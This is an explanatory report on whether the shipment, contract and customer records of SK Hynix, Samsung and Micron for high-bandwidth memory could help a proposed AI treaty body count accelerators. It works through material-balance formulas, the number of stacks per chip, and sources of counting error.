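# Memory makers' shipment and customer records as a way to monitor an AI treaty

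## Why would an AI treaty look at the books of memory makers?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory that sits directly beside a processor and supplies it with data much faster than ordinary memory can. Almost every leading AI accelerator (a processor package built to train and run AI models) needs it. Three companies make nearly all of the world's HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Like any manufacturer, they keep records of what they ship and who buys it.

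Several research groups have drafted international agreements that would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Such an agreement depends on knowing how many accelerators exist and who holds them, and the memory makers' records of HBM shipments could provide a starting figure for the number of accelerators. No such agreement is in force, and no rule requires the memory makers to report their HBM customers to an international body.

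### From memory wafer to data center

An accelerator can only work as fast as data reaches it. Processors have improved much faster than memory, a gap that William Wulf and Sally McKee named the "memory wall" in 1994. Conventional DRAM (dynamic random-access memory, the standard working memory of computers) sits on separate chips and reaches the processor through relatively narrow channels on the motherboard. To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), manufacturers instead pile up several DRAM dies, which are small pieces of silicon circuitry, and connect them with vertical links called through-silicon vias. A logic die at the bottom, called the base die, passes data between the memory and the processor. The finished unit, called a stack, sits so close to the processor that the two can exchange data over many more channels at once, using less power.

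SK Hynix produced the first HBM in 2013, after working on it with the chip designer AMD. The first product to contain it was a 2015 AMD graphics chip for video games, and Nvidia brought it to data centers a year later. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), every major AI chip maker, including China's Huawei, now uses HBM, which accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip.

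A stack passes through several hands on its way to a data center. The memory maker fabricates DRAM wafers, cuts them into dies, assembles the dies into stacks and tests them. Another company, usually Taiwan's TSMC, fabricates the logic dies that do the calculating. A packaging plant then mounts stacks and logic dies side by side on a piece of silicon called an interposer to form one accelerator. TSMC dominates this step as well, and no other company can currently match its scale or yield (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Server vendors such as Dell and Supermicro build the accelerators into servers, and data center operators install the servers.

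Until the packaging step, a stack of HBM is a separate product with its own invoice and customs declaration. The US government used this in December 2024, when it restricted sales of HBM to China separately from sales of AI chips.

Outside analysts already try to reconstruct the flow of HBM from trade data. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) describes how the investment bank Bernstein estimated HBM revenue for the third quarter of 2026 from Korean export statistics for the regions where Samsung and SK Hynix finish their HBM. Bernstein arrived at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. This method works tolerably well for revenue, but it leaves a lot to inference. For example, Malaysia received 22% of Korea's HBM exports in September, and Bernstein could only estimate that SK Hynix supplied much of this. SK Hynix's own books would show how much it shipped there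 and to which customer.

### How concentrated the market is

In the second quarter of 2026, the most recent quarter with figures, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (rounded), according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier, their shares were 64%, 15% and 21%. Most of Samsung's gain came in a single quarter. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) links the shift to HBM4, the newest generation, for which Samsung was the first to complete validation while technical problems delayed mass production at SK Hynix.

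Other measures give somewhat different numbers. AI Frontiers put the three makers' combined share of HBM production at 97% in February 2026, measured in wafers. 권 reports that the bank UBS expects Samsung's share to reach 41% in 2027 and SK Hynix's 39%, measured in bits of storage capacity shipped.

Revenue is the least helpful of these measures for counting chips because memory prices have moved so much. *중 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026) cites Counterpoint figures showing that total DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year before, while the number of bits shipped grew only about 4%. A treaty body, the international organization that would receive and verify declarations, would therefore need figures in stacks, broken down by generation and capacity, and could not rely on market researchers' published shares instead.

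The market has stayed concentrated even as the companies' shares have changed. Three companies with headquarters in two countries would cover nearly the whole supply, but all three would have to take part, since even the smallest accounts for almost a fifth of sales. The main company outside this group is CXMT, a Chinese firm that had 10% of the overall DRAM market in the second quarter of 2026 but does not appear in Counterpoint's HBM ranking. There are also few buyers, and they often hold multi-year contracts. In TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026), Nvidia has the largest demand and Google's is growing fastest.

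### Why a limit on training needs a count of chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, published a full draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict AI training by the total number of calculations it takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The draft prohibits training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art when MIRI wrote the draft, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about three times the upper limit.

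A government cannot easily count the calculations in another country's training run, but it has a better chance of observing the hardware, since frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Scher and colleagues therefore translate the training limits into a limit on chips. They measure chip capacity in H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia accelerator from 2022). They assume that an H100 runs at half its peak speed in a low-precision number format, or roughly 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second. The number of seconds a cluster needs to reach the FLOP threshold is then the threshold divided by the product of 10<sup>15</sup> and the number of H100-equivalents.

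| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The draft treaty would require any set of chips larger than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A cheat who stayed below the threshold would need two years to reach the prohibited level. Scher and colleagues concede that clusters this small are hard to find, and they expect pressure to lower the threshold further. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year, which is one reason the draft restricts AI research as well as chips.

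Rules like these require compute accounting, which is a verified running total of the AI chips that companies have made, moved, installed and destroyed. The MIRI draft would require each country to submit a register of its clusters within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Such a register contains only what its owner chose to declare. To check it, the treaty body needs an independent figure, and production is the obvious source.

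### New chips and chips that already exist

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory treat tracking new chips and finding existing ones as separate problems. A few plants make all new chips, so inspectors could register each chip there and follow it to a monitored facility. If that worked, the search for hidden chips would be necessary only once, when the agreement took effect, because no new chips could be hidden after that.

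That one search would be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown holders. It identified the buildings that held only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large facilities.

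Scher and colleagues argue that old chips will matter even if new ones soon far outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. This seems right, since the table above shows that 1,000 chips are enough to cross the prohibited threshold in 12 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

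Unlike cameras and inspectors at a factory gate, which can only capture what happens after they arrive, shipment records also cover earlier years. If the memory makers have kept their books, a treaty body could add up several years of past HBM deliveries. Once it knew how many stacks each accelerator model takes, it could set a rough ceiling on the number of accelerators anyone could have built with that memory, even before locating any buildings. It could not use these records to find where a chip is today, since an invoice identifies only the buyer at the time of sale and chips change hands afterwards.

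Even a count accurate to within one percent could not rule out a hidden cluster far above the MIRI line. One percent of Epoch AI's figure of 20.2 million chips is about 200,000, and if each matched an H100, together they could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under an hour and a half. The count could still show inspectors that a large quantity was missing and who last had it, which would give them somewhere to start.

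A treaty with higher thresholds could tolerate larger errors in chip counts. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) says regulatory proposals often cite 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for a training run and 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second for a cluster. At the speed assumed above, that cluster would contain around 100,000 H100s, so an error of a few thousand chips would matter much less.

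### What the proposals would monitor

Article VI of the MIRI draft would have the treaty body monitor the production, sale, transfer and installation of new AI chips. Monitoring would start with the fabrication of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly. Where monitoring is not feasible, production would stop. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest that HBM and logic die production would be a good place to start because these steps are already bottlenecks in the supply chain. They also expect monitoring to have little effect on other products because, although some of the same processes produce smartphone chips, AI chips are easy to tell apart, partly by their large amount of HBM. The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written yet.

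Sales records also come up in Appendix D, which covers locating existing chips. Scher and colleagues want several years of records from chip companies (Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Huawei and some startups) and from server vendors such as Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo. They do not list the memory makers. National authorities would see the complete records, while spot checks on limited samples could be enough for international inspectors. For national authorities, they rate this tracking as very useful for clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more and only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or 16.

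Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry to which chip manufacturers, fabrication plants and semiconductor suppliers would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales records. Inspectors would check the entries against factory output logs, customs documents and the purchase data of large computing companies, in both regular and surprise audits. The detailed duties fall on manufacturers of high-performance AI chips, though "semiconductor suppliers" could include memory makers. HBM appears only in a separate list of items to track, which names the equipment for producing it.

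Neither proposal specifies who would declare HBM customer records, in what units or how often, or how anyone would match them to finished accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals, including these two, into categories. Their categories include tracking chip production and registering chip locations, but none covers memory makers' customer records.

Memory makers' records could be useful for monitoring Huawei, for example. Appendix D depends on Huawei's own sales records, which a suspicious foreign government would have little reason to trust. But Huawei has relied mainly on memory from Samsung. AI Frontiers reports an outside estimate that Huawei and other Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million Samsung stacks before the American restrictions of December 2024 took effect, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators at eight stacks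 each. Samsung's delivery records should show how many stacks it shipped and to which direct buyers, and a treaty body could compare them with what Huawei declared.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking new chips technically feasible because the supply chain is concentrated, with three HBM producers, one dominant packager and a single maker of the most advanced lithography machines. They argue that if tracking failed, governments could still halt production at these few firms. They explicitly leave legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles out of their analysis. For HBM customer records, those obstacles may well be harder to overcome than the technical ones, since the three producers already have the information but have strong commercial reasons to keep it confidential.

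## What do the memory makers know about who gets their HBM?

A memory maker knows how many HBM stacks it shipped, when, to which address and who paid for them. It usually also knows which accelerator they were meant for, because customers test and approve HBM for a particular product before buying it in volume. Its records generally end at the packaging plant, so they rarely show who ends up owning the finished accelerator.

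### What one order leaves behind

No memory maker has published the full paperwork for an HBM order. The table below combines the companies' public statements with the records that any large manufacturer needs for accounting, customs and quality control.

| Step | What happens | Data the memory maker would normally hold |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification | The customer tests samples for a particular accelerator | Customer, HBM version, accelerator project, number of samples, test results, approval date |
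| Contract | The two companies agree on supply for one or more years | Parties, products, committed volumes, pricing rules, deposits |
| Forecast | The customer updates its expected needs | Expected quantity by product and period |
| Purchase order | The customer orders a definite quantity | Part number, quantity, price, billing address, delivery address, requested date |
| Production | The memory maker builds and tests the stacks | Lot and serial numbers, plant, dates, test results, rejected units |
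| Shipment | A carrier takes the stacks to the delivery address | Quantity, lot numbers, recipient, dispatch date, customs declaration |
| Invoice | The memory maker bills the buyer | Payer, quantity, price, date |
| Return or credit | The customer sends back faulty stacks or receives a price adjustment | Original shipment, quantity, reason, replacement or refund |

A memory maker learns most about what its HBM will be used for during qualification, when a customer tests the HBM before approving it for a particular accelerator. In June 2026, Micron (2026) announced that it was shipping HBM4 in high volume for its "lead customer's platform" and had sent qualification samples to several other end-customers. It did not publicly name these customers, but it must know who they are and what they are testing.

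Memory makers also send out samples long before volume production. SK Hynix finished supplying samples of HBM4E, the version after HBM4, in the second quarter of 2026 and plans to mass-produce it in 2027, according to 박 and 권 (2026) in *SK하이닉스 "10여개 고객과 5년 LTA"⋯AI 메모리 공급부족 장기화 전망[컨콜종합]*. Qualification files could therefore give a treaty body months of warning that a company was developing a new accelerator. They would be much less useful for counting chips, since a customer can approve a sample and never build the product.

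During production, a lot number identifies each batch of HBM and a serial number identifies each stack. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, includes a serial number in the identification data that test equipment can read from a stack. If a memory maker stores these numbers with its delivery records, an inspector could in principle trace the memory in an accelerator back to its shipment. The companies have not said publicly how closely they link the numbers to delivery records.

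It can be unclear when a stack of HBM has shipped. Micron keeps inventory near key customers to deliver quickly, according to a company profile by Medici List. If it handles HBM this way, a stack could leave the factory weeks before anyone buys it. A treaty body that counted both the stack's transfer to a warehouse and its later delivery to the customer would count it twice. Any declaration would have to define shipment as a single event, such as the stack leaving the memory maker's custody.

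The first invoice may not be final either. At the end of August 2025, Micron had set aside $1.19 billion for amounts it expected to owe customers, including price adjustments and returns, up from $718 million a year earlier (edgar.tools' *Revenue and Customer Contract Liabilities* (2025) reproduces this part of its annual report). These sums cover all of Micron's products, and price adjustments may account for most of them, so they give little indication of how many HBM stacks were returned. Still, a count based on invoices alone would be too high if it ignored returns, and would count some deliveries twice if it treated replacements as new sales.

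### Who pays, who receives and who owns the chip

Up to four companies can be called the "customer" for a stack of HBM: the one that pays for it, the packaging plant that receives it, the designer of the accelerator, and the final owner of the chip. Sometimes one company fills several of these roles.

AMD is a fairly simple case because it both designs the accelerator and buys the memory. *AMD "메모리 공급사와 장기계약"…삼성전자로 추정* (박, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company told investors it had long-term contracts with some memory suppliers. It was also securing wafers, substrates, advanced packaging and memory for the following year. The memory stacks go to a packaging plant, and the finished accelerators go into servers that a cloud company may buy. The memory maker would have AMD's billing address and the packaging plant's delivery address on file, but it would have no reason to record the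 cloud company.

Google's accelerators, called TPUs, are harder to classify. At a strategy meeting in June 2026, Samsung executives reviewed HBM supply plans for individual customers including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Google, according to ANI's *Samsung Sharpens HBM Strategy, Seeks Long-Term AI Customer Deals* (2026). Broadcom helps Google develop TPUs, so memory for the same TPU could appear under either company's name, depending on which one placed the order. But Google runs many of its TPUs in its own data centers, so the memory maker can make a reasonable guess about the final owner.

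These differences affect any count by country. If an American designer buys Korean memory for delivery to a plant in Taiwan, the stacks count toward the United States when sorted by payer but toward Taiwan when sorted by destination. The accelerators might end up in a third country. A useful declaration would therefore list the payer, the recipient and the designer separately, taking the designer from the qualification file.

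| Role | Where the memory maker would find the name | How reliable this is |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | Invoice and bank records | High |
| Packaging plant | Delivery address and proof of receipt | High |
| Designer | Qualification file and engineering correspondence | Usually high, lower if a distributor buys the memory |
| Final owner | No routine record | Low, unless the owner also designs the chip or buys the memory |

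After the stacks arrive, the packaging plant can hold them in stock, combine different shipments or lose some during assembly. The memory maker may hear about faulty stacks and will see new forecasts, but it has no routine way of knowing which stack went into which accelerator. A treaty body would need the packaging plant's records to learn that, and would also need sales records from the designer and the server vendor to find the accelerator's owner.

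Each memory maker also knows only about the part of a customer's supply that it provides. Samsung and SK Hynix both sell to Nvidia, and AMD spoke of several suppliers. SK Hynix might know how many stacks it sold to Nvidia without knowing how many Nvidia bought in total. Only someone with all three makers' records could calculate the total.

### The supply contracts of 2026

The memory shortage has led customers to commit to purchases much further ahead. All three memory makers now have long-term agreements (LTAs), multi-year contracts in which the maker commits to supply agreed volumes and the customer commits to buy them. Most of the headline figures cover all kinds of memory, including ordinary DRAM and often NAND, the flash memory used for storage. The companies' statements about HBM alone mostly concern 2027.

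| Company | Multi-year contracts, all memory | HBM alone |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix (October 2026) | 14 customers, over half of total capacity in 2027 and 2028 | Volumes and prices for 2027 settled |
| Samsung (October 2026) | 10 large customers and 10 more in talks, with a target of 60–70% of capacity in 2030 | Supply for 2027 sold out |
| Micron (September 2026) | 26 agreements with about $150 billion of revenue still to come | Most supply for 2027 under contract |

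SK Hynix has long-term supply contracts with 14 customers, including large cloud companies. The contracts usually last five years and let the price follow the market within a set range, according to 권 (2026) in *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*. Deposits give customers a reason to turn purchase plans into orders. SK Hynix also described its DRAM and HBM as effectively sold out through 2029. The signed contracts cover much less than that, and 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*, make clear that the sold-out claim includes demand still under negotiation.

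Samsung announced in July that it had signed five-year agreements with the five largest data center customers. Each agreement is extended by a year every year, and prepayments secure about 25% of the contracted volume (권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 공급 부족 2028년까지"…5대 빅테크와 5년 계약[컨콜종합]*). TechSpot's *Samsung is locking in five-year chip deals* (2026) adds that the agreements set minimum prices. By October Samsung had signed 10 large customers, and makers of phones, cars and network equipment were also interested. Covering 60–70% of its capacity with such agreements was still a goal for 2030, as 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*.

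Samsung's five-year agreements may contain little about HBM. EconoTimes' *KB Securities Estimates Samsung Has Booked 80% of 2027 Memory Output* (2026) reports the brokerage KB Securities' estimate that these agreements cover 70% of Samsung's planned output of conventional DRAM and NAND for 2027. Separate commitments cover all its planned HBM. If this is right, a treaty body that asked Samsung only for its five-year agreements could miss most of the HBM, so it should ask for every contract that includes HBM, whatever its duration.

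Micron's contracts, which it calls strategic customer agreements, are "take-or-pay", so the customer owes money for the agreed volume even if it does not take delivery. On its June earnings call, Micron (2026) described 16 agreements with binding commitments to buy specific volumes. They typically run for five years, to the end of 2030, but those with automotive customers generally run for three. Together, they covered about 20% of Micron's DRAM volume and a third of its NAND volume. They include HBM only "as appropriate". The customers backed the agreements with $22 billion, which S&P Global (2026) breaks down into about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit (bank guarantees of payment).

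Many of these customers have nothing to do with AI accelerators. Fortune (2026) lists four hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and nine smaller automotive suppliers. A later agreement with General Motors covers low-power DRAM and two types of flash memory for vehicles, according to AutoTechInsight's *Micron signs long-term memory supply agreement with General Motors* (2026).

By the end of September, Micron had 26 agreements, some running to 2031, and customers' financial commitments had grown to $32 billion (鲍, 2026, *美光电话会*). On HBM specifically, *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026) reports only that Micron had contracts for most of its 2027 supply.

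Only a few of the contracts have publicly named parties. In June 2026, Nvidia and SK Hynix signed a multi-year agreement to develop and supply memory together (Shilov (2026), *Nvidia and SK hynix ink multi-year memory co-development and supply agreement*). The following month, Nvidia and SK Hynix's parent, SK Group, announced a partnership worth more than $500 billion and signed letters of intent (Chen (2026), *SK Hynix and Nvidia strike long-term deal to co-develop next-generation HBM*). The partnership covers both next-generation memory and the construction of AI data centers, so nobody can calculate the number of HBM stacks from its value. Letters of intent also usually come before a binding contract.

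### What a contract adds to a delivery record

An auditor can compare a memory maker's delivery records with its contracts, which show what both sides expected to happen. Suppose a contract commits the maker to 100,000 stacks in a quarter, but its delivery records for that customer add up to only 80,000. The missing 20,000 might reflect a production delay, a cancellation or a switch to another product. The maker might also have sent them to someone else, or left a delivery out of its declaration. The auditor would not know which at first, but would know to ask about the shortfall.

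Deposits and prepayments provide another check because the accounts must show what happened to the money. In its 2025 financial year, Micron recognized $778 million in revenue from shipments against customer prepayments and other contract liabilities held at the start of the year, according to edgar.tools. To hide a delivery under such a contract, a memory maker would have to alter its shipment and payment records consistently, and the customer's books would have to match.

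A signed contract does not prove delivery, however. SK Hynix postponed some shipments of high-value products from the second quarter of 2026 to the second half of the year. 박 and 권 infer that these included HBM4. An observer who counted the planned volume as delivered would have overstated how much memory customers had received.

Customers can also change the product. According to 권 and 박, some want HBM with fewer layers, and SK Hynix's supply plans allow for a possible switch from 12-layer HBM4 to 8-layer HBM4E. With 1.2 million working DRAM dies, a memory maker could build 100,000 stacks of 12 layers or 150,000 stacks of 8 layers, ignoring losses in assembly. So if the contract states volumes in gigabytes or wafers, the number of stacks can change a lot without either side breaching it.

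Forecasts and requests are weaker evidence than signed volumes. SK Hynix reports that customers are asking for more than twice as much HBM as it can supply. Some of this is surely real demand, but a buyer who expects to receive only part of an order has a reason to ask for too much. This problem could last for years. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply until the end of the decade, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026).

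A contract also doesn't show what happened to the memory after delivery. The buyer may store it, resell it or build it into accelerators that sit in a warehouse. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer may even pay for memory that the memory maker never ships.

### What outsiders can already see

Some information about customers is already public, but it is much less detailed than the companies' own records. US and international accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but they don't require it to name the customer. Companies often give a broader figure too. For example, Micron's ten largest customers have historically provided about half of its revenue, according to Medici List.

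Such figures cover all products. Micron reports its HBM sales as part of its Cloud Memory Business Unit, which also sells other memory to large cloud companies. The unit had revenue of $13.8 billion in the quarter to May 2026, but an outsider cannot tell from this total how much HBM Micron sold or who bought it.

In South Korea, listed companies must notify the stock exchange of supply contracts worth at least 5% of the previous year's revenue, or 2.5% for the largest companies. These filings normally give the contract's value, dates and counterparty, but a company can postpone publication of sensitive details. In July 2025, Samsung disclosed a 22.8 trillion won contract to manufacture chips until the end of 2033 but withheld the customer's name, citing the customer's request to protect trade secrets. Elon Musk revealed within hours that the customer was Tesla. This contract was for logic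 chips, but the same disclosure rule applies to memory. Even a complete filing would not need to list individual deliveries or delivery addresses.

When companies keep names confidential, reporters have to rely on indirect evidence. AMD did not name the memory suppliers with which it has long-term contracts. 박 presents Samsung as the likely largest supplier, partly because the heads of the two companies met in Seoul in the spring and reportedly discussed memory supply. This inference may well be correct, but it would be a poor basis for a treaty declaration.

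Customs statistics record actual movements of goods, which makes them a better check on deliveries. But the published figures give totals by product category, month and country, without company names, so Bernstein had to guess SK Hynix's share of Korea's HBM exports to Malaysia. Some exports are also transfers between a company's own plants. Micron, for example, has advanced packaging in Taiwan and is preparing a site in Singapore that will package HBM. If it ships unfinished memory to one of these sites from a factory in another country, the statistics record an export even though no customer has received anything.

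The individual customs declarations behind these totals are more useful. They normally list the exporter, foreign recipient, quantity, value and date. When HBM crosses a border, the customs authority therefore has its own copy of part of the shipment record, which an auditor could compare with the memory maker's. The comparison would miss deliveries within one country, and the recipient on the form may be a packaging plant or a warehouse.

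## How would HBM shipments be turned into a count of AI chips?

An auditor who knows how many HBM stacks a packaging plant received can estimate how many accelerators it made. The auditor subtracts the stacks that never went into an accelerator, divides the rest by the number of stacks in each accelerator, and allows for accelerators that failed. The memory makers' records supply the starting figure, but most of the corrections depend on what happened at the packaging plant.

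### The material balance

A material balance is a check that opening stock plus inflow equals outflow plus closing stock. At a packaging plant, the inflow is the stacks that memory makers shipped to it during the quarter. The plant sends some back or scraps them, keeps some on the shelf, and assembles the rest into accelerators:

Stacks assembled = stacks shipped − rise in the plant's stock − returns and scrap

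If the plant's stock fell during the quarter, the rise is negative and the plant assembled more stacks than it received.

Some of the assembled accelerators do not work. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components treats the HBM in a failed package as lost, since the plant discards it with everything else. The share of assembled accelerators that work is the packaging yield. The number of working accelerators is therefore:

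Accelerators made = (stacks shipped − rise in stock − returns and scrap) × packaging yield ÷ stacks per accelerator

"Scrap" here means only stacks that the plant lost before assembly. If it included the memory in failed packages, the auditor would subtract that memory twice.

Epoch AI does the same calculation in reverse. It multiplies estimated chip sales by the memory in each chip, divides by the yield and compares the result with the estimated supply of HBM. It works in dollars because its estimates of total supply are of the market's value. A treaty body with the memory makers' records could count stacks directly.

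If a customer makes several models, the auditor draws up a balance for each and adds the results. Converting the total to H100-equivalents takes one more step:

H100-equivalents = (number of model A × speed of A relative to an H100) + (number of model B × speed of B relative to an H100) + …

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures a chip's speed by the peak number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second. Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPU v7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This comparison is based on specifications, and performance in real use can differ.

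### Stacks per accelerator

The number of HBM stacks per chip varies a lot between models. Nvidia's H200 has six. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, calculates that the memory for 100,000 H200s would be enough for roughly 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which implies eight stacks per B200.

For other chips, dividing the published memory capacity by the capacity of one stack usually gives the number of stacks. In HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, a layer normally holds 3 GB, so a stack of 8 layers holds 24 GB and a stack of 12 layers holds 36 GB. HBM4 stacks of 12 layers also hold 36 GB. The last column below shows the division wherever a stack count was calculated this way.

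| Accelerator | Memory | Stacks | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 5 | 80 ÷ 16 (older HBM3) |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 6 | IFP |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 8 | Implied by IFP |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 8 | 288 ÷ 36 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 8 | 288 ÷ 36 |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 8 | 288 ÷ 36 |
| AMD MI455X | 432 GB | 12 | 432 ÷ 36 |
| Google TPU v7 | 192 GB | 8 | 192 ÷ 24 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 96 GB | 4 | 96 ÷ 24 |
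| Amazon Trainium3 | 144 GB | 4 | 144 ÷ 36 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 64 GB | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 8 | AI Frontiers |

Suppose a customer receives 1.2 million stacks and all of them end up in working chips. It could make 200,000 H200s, which count as 200,000 H100-equivalents because the two chips have the same peak speed. It could instead make 150,000 B200s, which would count as about 340,000 H100-equivalents, since IFP estimates that a given number of stacks supports 1.7 times as much processing in B200s as in H200s. For Microsoft's Maia 200, the ratio to the H200 is close to 2.6.

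A treaty body therefore needs to know which chip model the memory went into, and the part number on the invoice may not be enough to identify it. The H200, the B200 and the TPU v7 all use 8-layer HBM3E. IFP points out that Nvidia can move these stacks between its own products without the memory makers changing what they produce. The qualification files would list both chips, so only the packaging plant could report how many of each it built.

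Counting gigabytes instead of stacks makes the chip count less certain. With 57.6 million GB of HBM, Nvidia could make 300,000 B200s or 200,000 B300s, although both models use eight stacks. The H200 has 76% more memory than the H100 but no more processing power. Nvidia's financial reports combine sales of the two, so Epoch AI had to estimate the mix from six pieces of public evidence, such as press reports of when H200 deliveries began. The memory makers' part numbers would help distinguish H100s from H200s, because the two chips use different generations of HBM.

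The mix of models can also change quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000 chips, while their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's *AI chips*). An auditor who assumed that the average chip was unchanged would have missed almost a fifth of the computing power shipped that quarter.

### One maker, one customer, one quarter

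The following example uses invented numbers. A memory maker ships 1 million stacks to a packaging plant for a customer whose accelerator uses eight stacks. The customer has no other HBM supplier. During the quarter, the plant's stock rises from 150,000 stacks to 230,000, and the plant returns or scraps 20,000 before assembly. That leaves 900,000 stacks for assembly. With a packaging yield of 96%, the plant makes 900,000 × 0.96 ÷ 8 = 108,000 working accelerators.

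Simply dividing shipments by eight would give 125,000, which is 16% too high. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Accelerators made | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 108,000 | |
| Yield of 99% | 111,375 | +3,375 |
| Yield of 95% | 106,875 | −1,125 |
| Yield of 70% | 78,750 | −29,250 |
| No rise in stock | 117,600 | +9,600 |
| Another 100,000 stacks still in transit | 96,000 | −12,000 |
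| Six stacks per accelerator | 144,000 | +36,000 |

Packaging yield has a fairly small effect on the chip count when the packaging line is well established. Epoch AI estimates a yield of 95–99% for CoWoS-S, the TSMC process used for the H200, TPUs and AMD's chips. It assumes a somewhat lower yield for CoWoS-L, the more complex process used for the B200 and B300. Yield becomes a serious problem when a plant is new or its operator is inexperienced, and few outsiders can see inside such a plant.

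Stock is harder to estimate from outside. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia had $3.8 billion of raw materials on its books. Epoch AI attributes 70–80% of Nvidia's inventory to AI chips and assumes that HBM makes up 30–70% of the raw materials for them. If the AI chip share is 75%, Nvidia would have held between $0.9 billion and $2 billion of HBM. At $15 per gigabyte and 36 GB per stack, that is about 1.6 million to 3.7 million stacks, enough for 200,000 to 460,000 accelerators. An auditor with access to the warehouse could count the stacks directly.

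Timing causes errors even when every figure is correct. Epoch AI assumes that HBM goes into packaging about eight weeks before the accelerator is sold, so it assigns two-thirds of the memory in a quarter's sales to the quarter before. Suppose a company sells 120,000 accelerators in one quarter and 144,000 in the next. In the earlier quarter, it uses enough memory for a third of the 120,000 and two-thirds of the 144,000, or 136,000 accelerators in total. Someone who compared that memory with the same quarter's sales would conclude that 16,000 accelerators were missing.

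Finished chips can also wait much longer than eight weeks for a buyer. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. At six stacks each, they held 4.2 million stacks of HBM that would appear in the memory makers' shipments but not in Nvidia's sales. The balance should therefore count accelerators when the plant finishes them, and a separate record should track them to the customer. Adding up several quarters also helps, because memory that was in transit or in stock at the end of March has usually been built into a chip by December. For the same reason, Epoch AI trusts its annual totals more than its quarterly ones.

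### A 70% yield for some stacks and none for others

An AI Frontiers article is a good test of the formula because it converts HBM into Huawei chips twice. It estimates that Chinese companies will make about 7 million units of HBM in 2026. At eight stacks per chip and a 70% yield, the formula gives 7 million × 0.7 ÷ 8 = 612,500 chips, which matches the article's figure of about 600,000.

AI Frontiers estimates that the 13 million Samsung stacks Chinese companies had stockpiled were enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips. This estimate appears to allow for no losses, since 13 million stacks at eight per chip is enough for 1.625 million chips. With the same 70% yield, the stockpile would be enough for 1,137,500 chips, which is 487,500 fewer than with no losses.

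AI Frontiers defines the yield as the share of packaged AI chips that work, so it should not depend on who made the memory. The stockpile figure may come from an outside analyst who expected a higher yield. A 95% yield, for instance, would give about 1.54 million, fairly close to the published number. If so, the estimate for Chinese HBM is probably too low.

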